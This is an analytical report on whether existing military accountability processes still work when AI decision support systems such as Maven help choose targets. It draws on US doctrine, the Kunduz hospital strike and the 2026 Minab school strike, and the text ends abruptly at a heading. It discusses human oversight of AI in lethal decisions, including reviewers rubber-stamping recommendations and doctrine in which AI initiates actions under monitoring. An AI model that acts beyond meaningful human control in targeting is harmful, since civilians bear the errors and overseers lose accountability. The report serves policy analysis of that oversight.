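# Military accountability when AI assists the decision: which existing processes carry over and which assumptions fail

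## How armed forces account for the use of force when people decide

Military accountability is how armed forces make their members answer for the use of force. The law of war permits much of the killing and destruction that soldiers, sailors and aircrews carry out under orders. To curb unlawful force, staffs review targets before a strike, commanders issue rules of engagement that limit what their forces may do during it, and investigators work out afterwards what happened and who was at fault.

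Armed forces built their accountability processes for decisions that people make. In the past decade, several have begun using artificial intelligence to help find and choose targets, and many governments hold that the existing processes also cover AI-assisted decisions. Judging that position requires knowing what the processes involve and how well they worked before AI was introduced. The United States has released enough of its targeting doctrine to serve as the main example.

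### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In ordinary military use, responsibility belongs to whoever had the task or made the decision. A commander who approves a strike is responsible for it even if nobody ever asks about it. Accountability starts when somebody asks. The commander must then explain the decision, and a person with authority judges the explanation. If the judgement is unfavourable, there are consequences, and the organisation corrects any fault the inquiry found. Legal liability is narrower than either because it exists only where a particular rule, with its own test, lets a court punish a person or requires a state to make amends.

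The law professor Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that a person is guilty of a war crime only if they acted wilfully, and that a state is legally responsible only if it committed an internationally wrongful act. She thinks both standards are right, but together they leave a loophole for accidents and don't guarantee compensation for the people harmed. An armed force's own processes are therefore usually the only form of accountability for a mistaken strike.

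### The legal duties behind the processes

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to direct it only at combatants and military objectives, a duty called distinction. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis in an online law and policy journal, emphasizes that last phrase. Once a barracks has become a clinic, it is a civilian building, even if an old map still marks it as a barracks. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it still does.

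Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids commanders to attack if they expect civilian deaths and damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They make that comparison beforehand, in good faith, with the facts they have. They have to use judgement because there is no common unit for weighing the military value of destroying a radar station against the lives of a family.

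Armed forces must also take feasible precautions, which means doing what is practicable to verify the target and spare civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US military instruction since revised, ties "feasible" to the information reasonably available at the time to those planning, authorising or carrying out the attack, and to all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. The law allows a crew under fire to do less checking than a headquarters with a month to prepare.

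Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States never became a party to it, but lawyers widely regard its provisions on military objectives and precautions as customary law that binds every state. As Just Security explains, however, US lawyers accept an attack that rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. If the target turns out to have been a hospital, any later inquiry therefore focuses on what the people involved believed, why they believed it and what they did to find out.

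### Target review before a strike

US target review follows a six-phase cycle described in the main doctrine on it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). The commander sets objectives; the staff develops and ranks targets; specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; analysts assess the result. A staff may run several phases at once.

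Suppose an analyst thinks a warehouse holds missiles. The analyst opens an electronic target folder, a file of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on that site. Colleagues add details of what the building is, what it does for the enemy and exactly where a weapon should land. Once the folder meets the command's standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

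The next step is vetting, in which analysts from the wider intelligence agencies check whether the command has understood the site correctly. Under the 2018 doctrine, this step is optional. The commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mistaken identity or may serve civilians as well as the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would swamp the agencies and leave them too little time for the risky cases. They add that the agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to strike, and that vetting does not make the agencies share the risk of the decision. This keeps the commander accountable for the strike, however many analysts have looked at the warehouse.

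A board then validates the target by asking whether hitting the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the board is satisfied, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the strike must meet conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

The no-strike list records protected sites. Each regional command keeps one for its own area, which its commander approves. Under the 2015 instruction, the most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams whose failure would flood civilians. Housing, markets and most public utilities make up a second, less sensitive category. Staff must compare the target lists with the no-strike list whenever either changes, and must also check every fast-moving target against it. A site can lose its protection.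 If the enemy stores weapons in a school, for example, the commander may approve an attack on it. Before attacking a hospital that has lost its protection, the attacker must give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply.

Listed sites are also not always legally protected. Germany made this point in a formal reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), noting that the alliance may list a site purely for policy reasons, so an attack on a listed site does not always break the law. An investigator who finds that a unit hit a listed building has therefore found a failure of process, but must still determine whether the attack was lawful.

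The next step, estimating civilian harm, is the most technical part of the review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce it to five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, reduce the damage and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that number excessive relative to the expected advantage, or high enough that someone more senior must decide?

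Analysts work through up to five levels. At each one they draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from tables of weapon effects, and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, they record a "low" estimate and stop. Otherwise they go up a level, where the radius is based on tighter restrictions on the weapon, such as a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. At the first three levels, the tolerated risk is a less than 10 percent chance that an unprotected person standing in the open is seriously wounded. At the fourth, the limit is less than 1 percent structural damage to neighbouring buildings, since people indoors die mainly when buildings collapse on them. Analysts estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level. The satellite or aerial images they use should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend that to 180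 if nothing suggests the area has changed.

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians and assumes that weapons work as designed, and they warn commanders not to mistake its figures for an exact science. Misidentification of targets is a bigger limit. According to a footnote in the same instruction, it causes most incidents of collateral damage, and Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to it. If the warehouse is actually a clinic, an estimate of who is standing near it is of little use. The most elaborate calculation in the process therefore addresses half of the problem or less, and the step in which outsiders check the identification is optional.

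Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise at each level of command on whether a target is lawful. They work from the same folder as everyone else. A legal review based on out-of-date intelligence would not uncover the underlying error, according to Just Security. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the prioritised list. Targets that exceed set limits on civilian harm or political risk go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

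All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which a staff has days or weeks. Dynamic targeting deals with opportunities that appear during the current operation, usually within a 24-hour window, and follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standard of diligence to both, but accept that the staff may know less about a fast-moving target before the strike. An air controller on the ground or the aircrew may estimate civilian harm verbally. The 2015 instruction describes this field estimate as a degraded mode with more room for risk, and calls for units to document it for later review. The Joint Chiefs do not require the estimate for aircraft guns of 105 millimetres or less, including the cannon on a gunship, though the crew must still apply the legal duties, which they do in their heads.

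### Rules of engagement during it

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom the force may fight. They may be stricter than the law but never looser. Some are tactical, such as the standard of identification a pilot must meet before firing. Others govern who decides, setting how much expected civilian harm a local commander may accept in a given operation and when the decision must go to a higher authority. The rules for an operation also specify whether forces may attack sites that both soldiers and civilians use, such as power stations.

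For years that threshold could be a number. Under the 2015 instruction, political leaders or senior commanders could set a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". If the cutoff was five, for example, a strike that analysts expected to kill six civilians would need approval from higher up. The US military dropped the number from its doctrine in 2018, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that casualty estimates alone would not settle whether to authorise a strike or pass the decision upward. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss what level of harm is acceptable. The Pentagon answered that its estimates are rigorous and that it keeps updating the method.

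Both sides have a point about the decision itself, because a fixed number can turn into a quota. But the number helped with accountability afterwards, because an investigator could compare it with the estimate. It is much harder to show that a commander weighed things badly than that a commander ignored a limit. More generally, rules of engagement turn broad legal standards into orders, and militaries know how to prove that someone disobeyed an order. Self-defence is an exception throughout. Neither the rules nor the estimation method takes away that right, so troops who report that they are under attack can call for fire through a much shorter process.

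### Investigation after it

States must investigate credible allegations that their forces have seriously violated the law of war. This obligation comes from customary law, and the US military has written it into its Law of War Manual and a standing instruction that makes reporting mandatory. Just Security stresses that a credible allegation is enough to trigger the obligation to investigate, even if no violation has been proven.

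The process begins with a report that civilians may have died, which may come from the unit itself, a charity, a journalist or a relative. Staff then carry out a civilian casualty assessment, comparing the allegation with strike records, video and other intelligence to decide whether US forces probably caused the harm. They hardly consider blame at this stage. If the case is serious, a commander orders a command investigation. An appointed officer takes statements, collects recordings and logs, reconstructs events and recommends what to do.

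Commanders can counsel people, send them for retraining, reprimand them in writing or remove them from their posts, all without a court. They can also refer a case to a court martial, which can send people to prison. The prosecution need not prove a war crime, because US military law makes even negligent dereliction of duty an offence. The chain of command chooses among these options. The organisation that carried out the strike also decides how to investigate it, whom to blame and whether to punish them, and critics raise this after almost every bad case.

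### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by the charity Doctors Without Borders in the Afghan city of Kunduz. US special forces on the ground, supporting Afghan troops, had called in the strike. An AC-130 circles its target and fires cannon from its side, and this one fired for about 30 minutes. According to Doctors Without Borders (2016), 42 people died, including 14 of its staff.

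The Kunduz hospital had taken the steps available to a protected site. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), a report on the Pentagon briefing about the strike, records that US commanders had received the building's coordinates well before the attack. During the attack, officials from the charity that ran the hospital telephoned and emailed commanders in Kabul.

People had taken every step in this chain, so investigators could question someone about each one. They could ask the special forces which building they meant and how they had described it. They could ask the crew what they saw, what they took it to be and who cleared them to fire. They could ask headquarters who held the hospital's coordinates, whether anyone compared them with the target, and who answered when the charity called. Witnesses forget and sometimes protect themselves, but investigators could check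 each answer against other people's answers and the records. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a later training briefing, covers the night from the positions of the command element, the aircraft and the ground.

The investigation of the Kunduz hospital strike took six months and ran to some 3,000 pages. In November 2015, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, conceded that "we failed to meet our own high standards" (Campbell 2015, *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*). When the full findings came out the following April, General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, blamed a combination of unintentional human errors, process errors and equipment failures, and said that none of the personnel knew they were striking a hospital. *Centcom Commander*, a Pentagon news report (Garamone 2016), also lists communications breakdowns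 and the stress of combat. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) noted that the military's account had by then changed several times.

Nobody knew, even though the coordinates were on file. The most likely explanation is that the command had the information and the people firing did not. Crootof argues that confirmation bias, the habit of fitting ambiguous facts to what one already believes, also led the operators to take unclear signs as proof that they had the right building. Many people share responsibility for a failure of this kind, and the penalties reflected that.

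The US military disciplined 16 people for the hospital strike, including a two-star general, the crew of the gunship and members of the special forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining. The Pentagon withheld their names. Nobody faced a court martial, because the military concluded that the strike was not a war crime, and the Defense Department turned down calls for an independent inquiry, as RFE/RL (2016) reported. Doctors Without Borders got a two-hour spoken briefing the day before the report's release and first saw the report when the public did.

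This process provided partial accountability. The military published a long explanation, but only the chain of command passed judgement. The consequences were light for 42 deaths, and the victims had no part in deciding them. Even so, investigators established roughly what had gone wrong and who had contributed to it, and the services could use the findings in teaching.

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after operators misidentified their target. That December, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

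Any comparison with AI-assisted decisions has to start from that record of human decisions. Armed forces could usually establish who did what, but often did not punish them.

### Decision support systems and Maven

An AI decision support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who then decides. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, and that most of these follow fixed rules. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check the formula. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large data sets, and it is often difficult to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are also wary of the word "support", because it presumes that the software strengthens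 the human role, and in some cases it appears to weaken it.

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some experts count landmines in the category. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons in one phase of the targeting cycle, mission execution. Decision support systems can be used in almost every phase.

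Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also differ in how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may fire at once, whereas someone has to act on a decision support system's mistake before anybody gets hurt. That person is the reason to think ordinary accountability might still work. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction can blur in use, since people who rely too heavily on the software may end up passively approving whatever it recommends.

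The best-known system of this type is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, which the company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that draws on many sources; US Central Command's version used 179 in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts remain responsible for checking those labels.

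The user handles the later phases on the same screen. After choosing a detected target, the user can compare the aircraft and weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, see the software's proposed ranking, then order the strike and watch the result through the sensors. In US doctrine, these steps correspond to target development, matching weapons to targets, assigning forces, execution and assessment, and Maven is used in all of them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. With a newer layer of large language models, users can ask questions in plain English and get suggested courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude powered that layer when the war with Iran began in February 2026. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after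 a dispute over the terms of use.

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent, separately budgeted programme. CSIS infers that it has about 80,000 users from the growth rate that Palantir reports. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. An assessment of earlier exercises found that one Army corps using Maven, with a targeting cell of about 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the labour that disappeared was clerical. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, recalls analysts spending 97 percent of their time just gathering data. But some of those 2,000 people could presumably also have noticed that a building was the wrong one, and told an investigator afterwards what they had seen.

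## The claim that existing rules carry over, and what it assumes

Governments that use AI in targeting mostly hold that the accountability rules and processes made for human operators also work for AI-assisted decisions, a position this report calls the transfer claim. The United States made the claim most plainly in 2025, when the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239. It replied that the law of war already covers AI in armed conflict "just like it does for the use of any military capabilities", and that states and individuals remain legally responsible for what they do with it. It also extended the claim beyond the law to the frameworks that hold US personnel to account for everything else they do, such as the reporting and investigation of possible law-of-war violations.

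Allied governments use softer wording for much the same position. By March 2025, 58 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. Its ten measures include training personnel, defining each system's purpose and testing it rigorously. In its policy JSP 936, Britain's Ministry of Defence asks for "appropriate human oversight". NATO calls for "clear human responsibility" in its 2021 AI principles. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, treats the American, British and NATO phrases as different policy wordings with the same underlying law.

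The United States has defended its wording longest in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since the 2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) traces the American position through those talks. In 2019, states adopted eleven principles, including that people cannot delegate responsibility to machines. At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or something close to it. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

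Good faith depends on what an officer honestly believed, while meaningful control depends on what the officer was able to do, such as understand a recommendation and stop it. An officer who takes ordinary care but trusts a wrong recommendation, with no practical way of discovering the error, therefore meets the American good-faith standard without having had meaningful control.

The talks were meant to produce recommendations for a review conference in November 2026, and some states wanted a binding instrument by then. According to Mako and Al-Thani, the United States would rather implement existing law than negotiate new treaty obligations.

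### Directive 3000.09

The American position in Geneva comes from a domestic policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. It chiefly requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and the machine engages it.) Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and the data sources. The directive also makes the transfer claim an order by applying existing rules to the people around the new weapon. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the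 law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although officials sometimes suggest that it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. But Horowitz (2025), a former official whose job included updating the directive in 2022, lists the human-in-the-loop requirement among the myths he wants to dispel in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive's text supports him, since it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a symposium covered by The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable, but that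 he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

A bigger limitation for AI decision support is that the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System does not fire anything, so it appears to fall outside the directive. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. The best-known US policy on AI and force therefore seems not to cover the software that American staffs most commonly use to find targets. As a remedy, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes classifying the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

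The categories are unclear even for weapons. Some can already operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy limit how troops use them, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. That label generally exempts them from the senior review.

The department's five ethical principles for AI, which date from 2020, do cover decision support software. Under one of them, traceability, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of how a system works and be able to audit it. In 2022 the department divided the work of applying the principles into 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026. The department's goal was to finish 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025, and it had finished about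 55 percent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The division that supports the effort had filled three of its ten posts. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials also acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the guidelines. These findings do not show that a particular system is unsafe, but they do mean that the United States has not yet fully implemented the policy framework it cites as a reason for confidence.

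### What changed in 2026

While US diplomats were defending the existing rules, the Pentagon was changing the procedures for applying them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption and make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. In April the department approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine to replace the 2018 one. It has not published the new edition, but Bloomberg saw internal documents and reported the change on June 25.

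Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises Bloomberg's report that a human operator starts each action under the earlier procedures, whereas the revision envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine as referring to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that it also warns against over-reliance on AI output. Wondrasek reads this as a change in the commander's job, from initiating strikes to monitoring them. Amoussou's wording is more tentative. The revised doctrine may authorise such systems now or only describe where the technology is heading, and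 outsiders can't tell which until the Pentagon releases the text. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the American submission to the UN, which cites the public availability of US policies as evidence of leadership.

Wondrasek also relays Craig Douglas Albert's argument, made in the online journal War on the Rocks, that oversight means little if people mechanically approve recommendations under time pressure. Albert adds that a policy about weapons does not address errors that enter earlier, when a person or system first identifies the target.

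Directive 3000.09 is due to change as well. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review the new version every year. Writing on September 8, Wondrasek still treated the 2023 version as current and the update as ordered. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since.

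According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum will preserve clear lines of accountability. The memorandum's "Accountability" paragraph is narrower. It makes commanders answerable for matters of censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. Civilians in a country under attack are covered only by other passages, such as the requirement that AI systems operate in accordance with applicable law.

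The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive applies that phrase to weapons, and the bill would extend it to the planning that decision support systems do. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, and its drafters had not said what such judgement would involve.

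### The case for carrying the rules over

The legal part of the case is strong. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to any attack, whatever equipment the attacker uses. An officer has to verify a target whether the information comes from binoculars, a radar or a neural network. If the law applied only to technologies it named, every invention would open a gap in the law until states agreed on a treaty, and more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has not produced one. The United States also argues that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, and that no rule prohibits AI as such.

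Supporters can also point out that armed forces have long used computers to calculate artillery firing tables, and used them to aim naval guns in the Second World War. The American submission lists later examples, including the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and missiles that find their target after launch. A ship's captain who orders such a launch probably couldn't explain the guidance software but is still responsible for the launch. The captain relies on testers, trainers and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon. Commanders have also always depended on human analysts, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly.

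This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a commander must understand a machine to answer for using it, but it covers some uses of AI better than others. With most guided weapons, a person has decided what to attack and the machine gets the warhead there, so testers can measure how often it hits. Air defence systems can pick their own targets, but they choose among incoming missiles and aircraft. A decision support system may contribute to the judgement that a building is a barracks, which is the judgement the commander has to answer for. The comparison with analysts has a similar weakness. A commander who doubts an analyst can ask for the reasons, question a weak point and remember next time that this person tends to overstate things.

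A third argument for relying on existing rules is that a single standard may not suit every weapon. Mako and Al-Thani compare a ship's defensive system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack with a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, over a crowded city. The defensive system may need much less human input in real time. A standard strict enough for the city could leave the ship unable to defend itself, but loosening it to protect the ship would make it reckless to use in the city. The US government also fears that a vague standard would outlaw systems that many armed forces have used for decades.

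That argument is persuasive for weapons that must react within seconds. It is less persuasive for decision support in deliberate targeting, where a minimum amount of checking would take time but would rarely endanger the people doing it. Variety among systems also supports having several standards, and does not by itself show that the word "appropriate" is enough.

The American submission also includes a humanitarian argument that people make many good-faith mistakes in war, which AI could reduce by helping commanders notice civilians and strike more accurately. It might, and because misidentification causes so much of the harm, even a modest improvement would save lives. But accuracy is a separate matter from accountability, since a force that makes half as many mistakes still has to explain the ones it makes.

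### "Any lawful use"

A contract dispute in early 2026 raised the question of whether existing law sufficiently limits military use of AI. Anthropic wanted its contract for Claude to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon resisted and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

In the American view, the law of war does not ban autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's exclusion would have ruled out uses that the law permits. If the law had already prohibited everything Anthropic objected to, the two clauses would have meant nearly the same thing and there would have been little to argue about.

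There is a respectable argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces through a chain of people who can be questioned and dismissed. A company that can veto a military use is outside that chain. If it withdrew a tool during an operation and people died, it is unclear who would be accountable. In the June memorandum, the White House turned this concern into policy. Agencies must ensure that no commercial entity can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Waivers can last at most a year.

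The argument for contractual limits is that law changes slowly and that a supplier may know better than the customer where its product is unreliable. A contract can also set a more specific limit than the word "appropriate" does. But a contract binds only its parties, and the public may never see it.

According to Mako and Al-Thani, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control. These requirements are stricter than the law. But the policy is the Pentagon's own, and the President has told it to rewrite the main directive. Unless the contract specifies a particular version, the limit can change when the policy does.

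The Centre for European Policy, a think tank, expects other suppliers to have the same dispute. Its paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* traces the dispute to the conditions under which companies now supply these models, in which accountability looks like an operational liability. The paper also argues that existing legal frameworks cannot close the resulting gaps. This stronger conclusion relies on what it calls preliminary evidence about how language models behave in crisis simulations and live operations.

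### Three meanings of the claim

People who argue about whether existing rules carry over often mean different things by the claim. It can mean that the rules still bind, so an attacker who uses AI has the same duties as one who doesn't. It can mean that the procedures still work, so target review still catches the errors it exists to catch. It can also mean that someone can still be held to the rules, because after a bad strike an investigator can identify a person who failed in a duty and somebody with authority can act on it.

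Few participants dispute that existing rules still bind when AI assists the decision. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a broad consensus on this but observes that governments are finding the principles easier to affirm than to implement. Critics mostly object to the procedures. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, to be lifted only if, among other conditions, the speed and scale of operations stay within what the people in control can mentally handle. DiNapoli, a major, also supports a stricter standard, arguing in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control.

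Existing rules can apply, and a reviewer can follow the procedure, without the mistake being caught. Suppose the warehouse that an analyst believed was a missile store is really a clinic, and that software flagged it. The reviewer has 20 seconds, the time that Israeli operators reportedly gave to each person on the target lists of an AI system called Lavender. The duty to take feasible precautions applies throughout the review, but the reviewer sees the same old map label that misled the software and approves the target.

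Then investigators look for the person at fault. The reviewer followed instructions and honestly believed the label. The commander relied on the review. A contractor entered the label years ago, when it was correct, and the engineers who chose that data source never knew which buildings it covered. Everyone was responsible for a task in the ordinary sense, but perhaps nobody breached a duty that a commander or a court could enforce.

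The failures can also occur separately. A slow and sceptical review might have saved the clinic even if nobody could have traced the fault afterwards. Or a general might accept the blame and resign over a strike that no reviewer could have stopped, without making the next review any better.

Official statements tend to move from saying that existing rules still bind to implying that they still work, without an argument connecting the two. After discussing the law of war, the American submission turns to the reporting and investigation of incidents, and states that these "also apply" when forces use AI. Officers certainly must still report and investigate, but whether an investigation will find anything out is a question of fact that no directive can settle.

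### The premises

To get from "the rules bind" to "the system of accountability works", several other things have to be true. Armed forces seldom had to state them while people did all the work. Set out as premises, they are:

1. **A reviewer has time to check.** Vetting, legal advice and civilian harm estimates all consist of people reading, comparing and asking questions. In a discussion of how lawyers should review these systems, Small Wars Journal warns that a person who has only moments to veto a machine's decision no longer has true control, and calls for realistic time standards.

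2. **The approver can judge the basis of a recommendation.** A signature on a target folder is supposed to mean that the signer found the reasons good enough. For that, the reasons have to be in the folder, in a form that the signer can evaluate. Small Wars Journal argues that an operator who cannot explain why the software recommended a target has no way to validate it.

3. **Whoever applies an order can interpret it.** Commanders write rules of engagement for trained people who understand the purpose of the operation and can recognise a case that the drafter did not foresee. The premise comes under strain if software starts actions itself, as the new targeting doctrine reportedly envisages.

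4. **Investigators can reconstruct the decision.** After Kunduz they could question the people involved and check their answers against the records. If software shaped the decision, they also need to know which version was running, what data it had and what it displayed.

5. **Investigators can trace fault to a person.** Military discipline and criminal law both look for an individual who intended something, knew something or failed to take care. The work behind an AI recommendation may involve many more people than a human recommendation does, and some of them are civilians in private companies.

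6. **Findings change later conduct.** A reprimand or a retraining course works on people, who remember it and tell their colleagues. Software goes on producing the same error until somebody changes the model, the data or the way that staff use them.

The rules bind even if all of these premises are false, so a government lawyer and a critic can both be right even when they seem to disagree. The premises about time, judgement and interpretation determine whether the procedures work before and during a strike. Holding someone to account afterwards depends on being able to reconstruct what happened and trace fault. If an inquiry's findings don't change conduct, it may satisfy the demand for an explanation but leave other families at risk from the same mistake.

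The premises also depend on one another. A reviewer who has no time will struggle to assess the software's reasons, however clearly they are presented. If the approver never understood the recommendation, even the most complete log may show an investigator only that a person pressed a button. But good records can partly make up for a hurried review, since they let the force find an error before repeating it.

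None of the six premises was ever wholly true of human decisions, and several partly failed at Kunduz. Requiring AI-assisted decisions to satisfy all six perfectly would set a standard that armed forces have never met. A fair test compares how well each premise holds for AI-assisted decisions with how well it held when people did the work.

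## The Minab school strike as a test case

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American forces attacked a naval base in the southern Iranian city of Minab and also hit the elementary school beside it. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven software throughout the campaign, but the mistake closely resembles one they made in 1999, long before they had such software. Comparing the two helps separate the failures that involved AI from those that did not.

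The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Outside investigators reconstructed the site's history from satellite images and the school's website, but nearly everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed officials who talked to reporters. The news reports mostly agree, though some may rely on the same few officials.

### From military compound to school

A week after the attack, Human Rights Watch (2026) described the school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, as standing just inside the edge of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards are a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Yuan (2026), summarising a CNN report of July 7 for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that satellite images show the school and the base sharing one site in 2013. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December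 2025 shows many people playing in the yard.

A 2018 image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That article is a partisan newsletter's summary of an investigation that Bloomberg published in September. The images are better evidence of when the fence was built than of when the building's use changed. It is unclear what the Guards once used the building for, or when the first pupils arrived.

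Anyone who checked public sources could have learned that the Minab site was a school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented the school's website, and Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this account from a Los Angeles Times report of late June 2026, which drew on people familiar with the inquiry.

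### The state of the target databases

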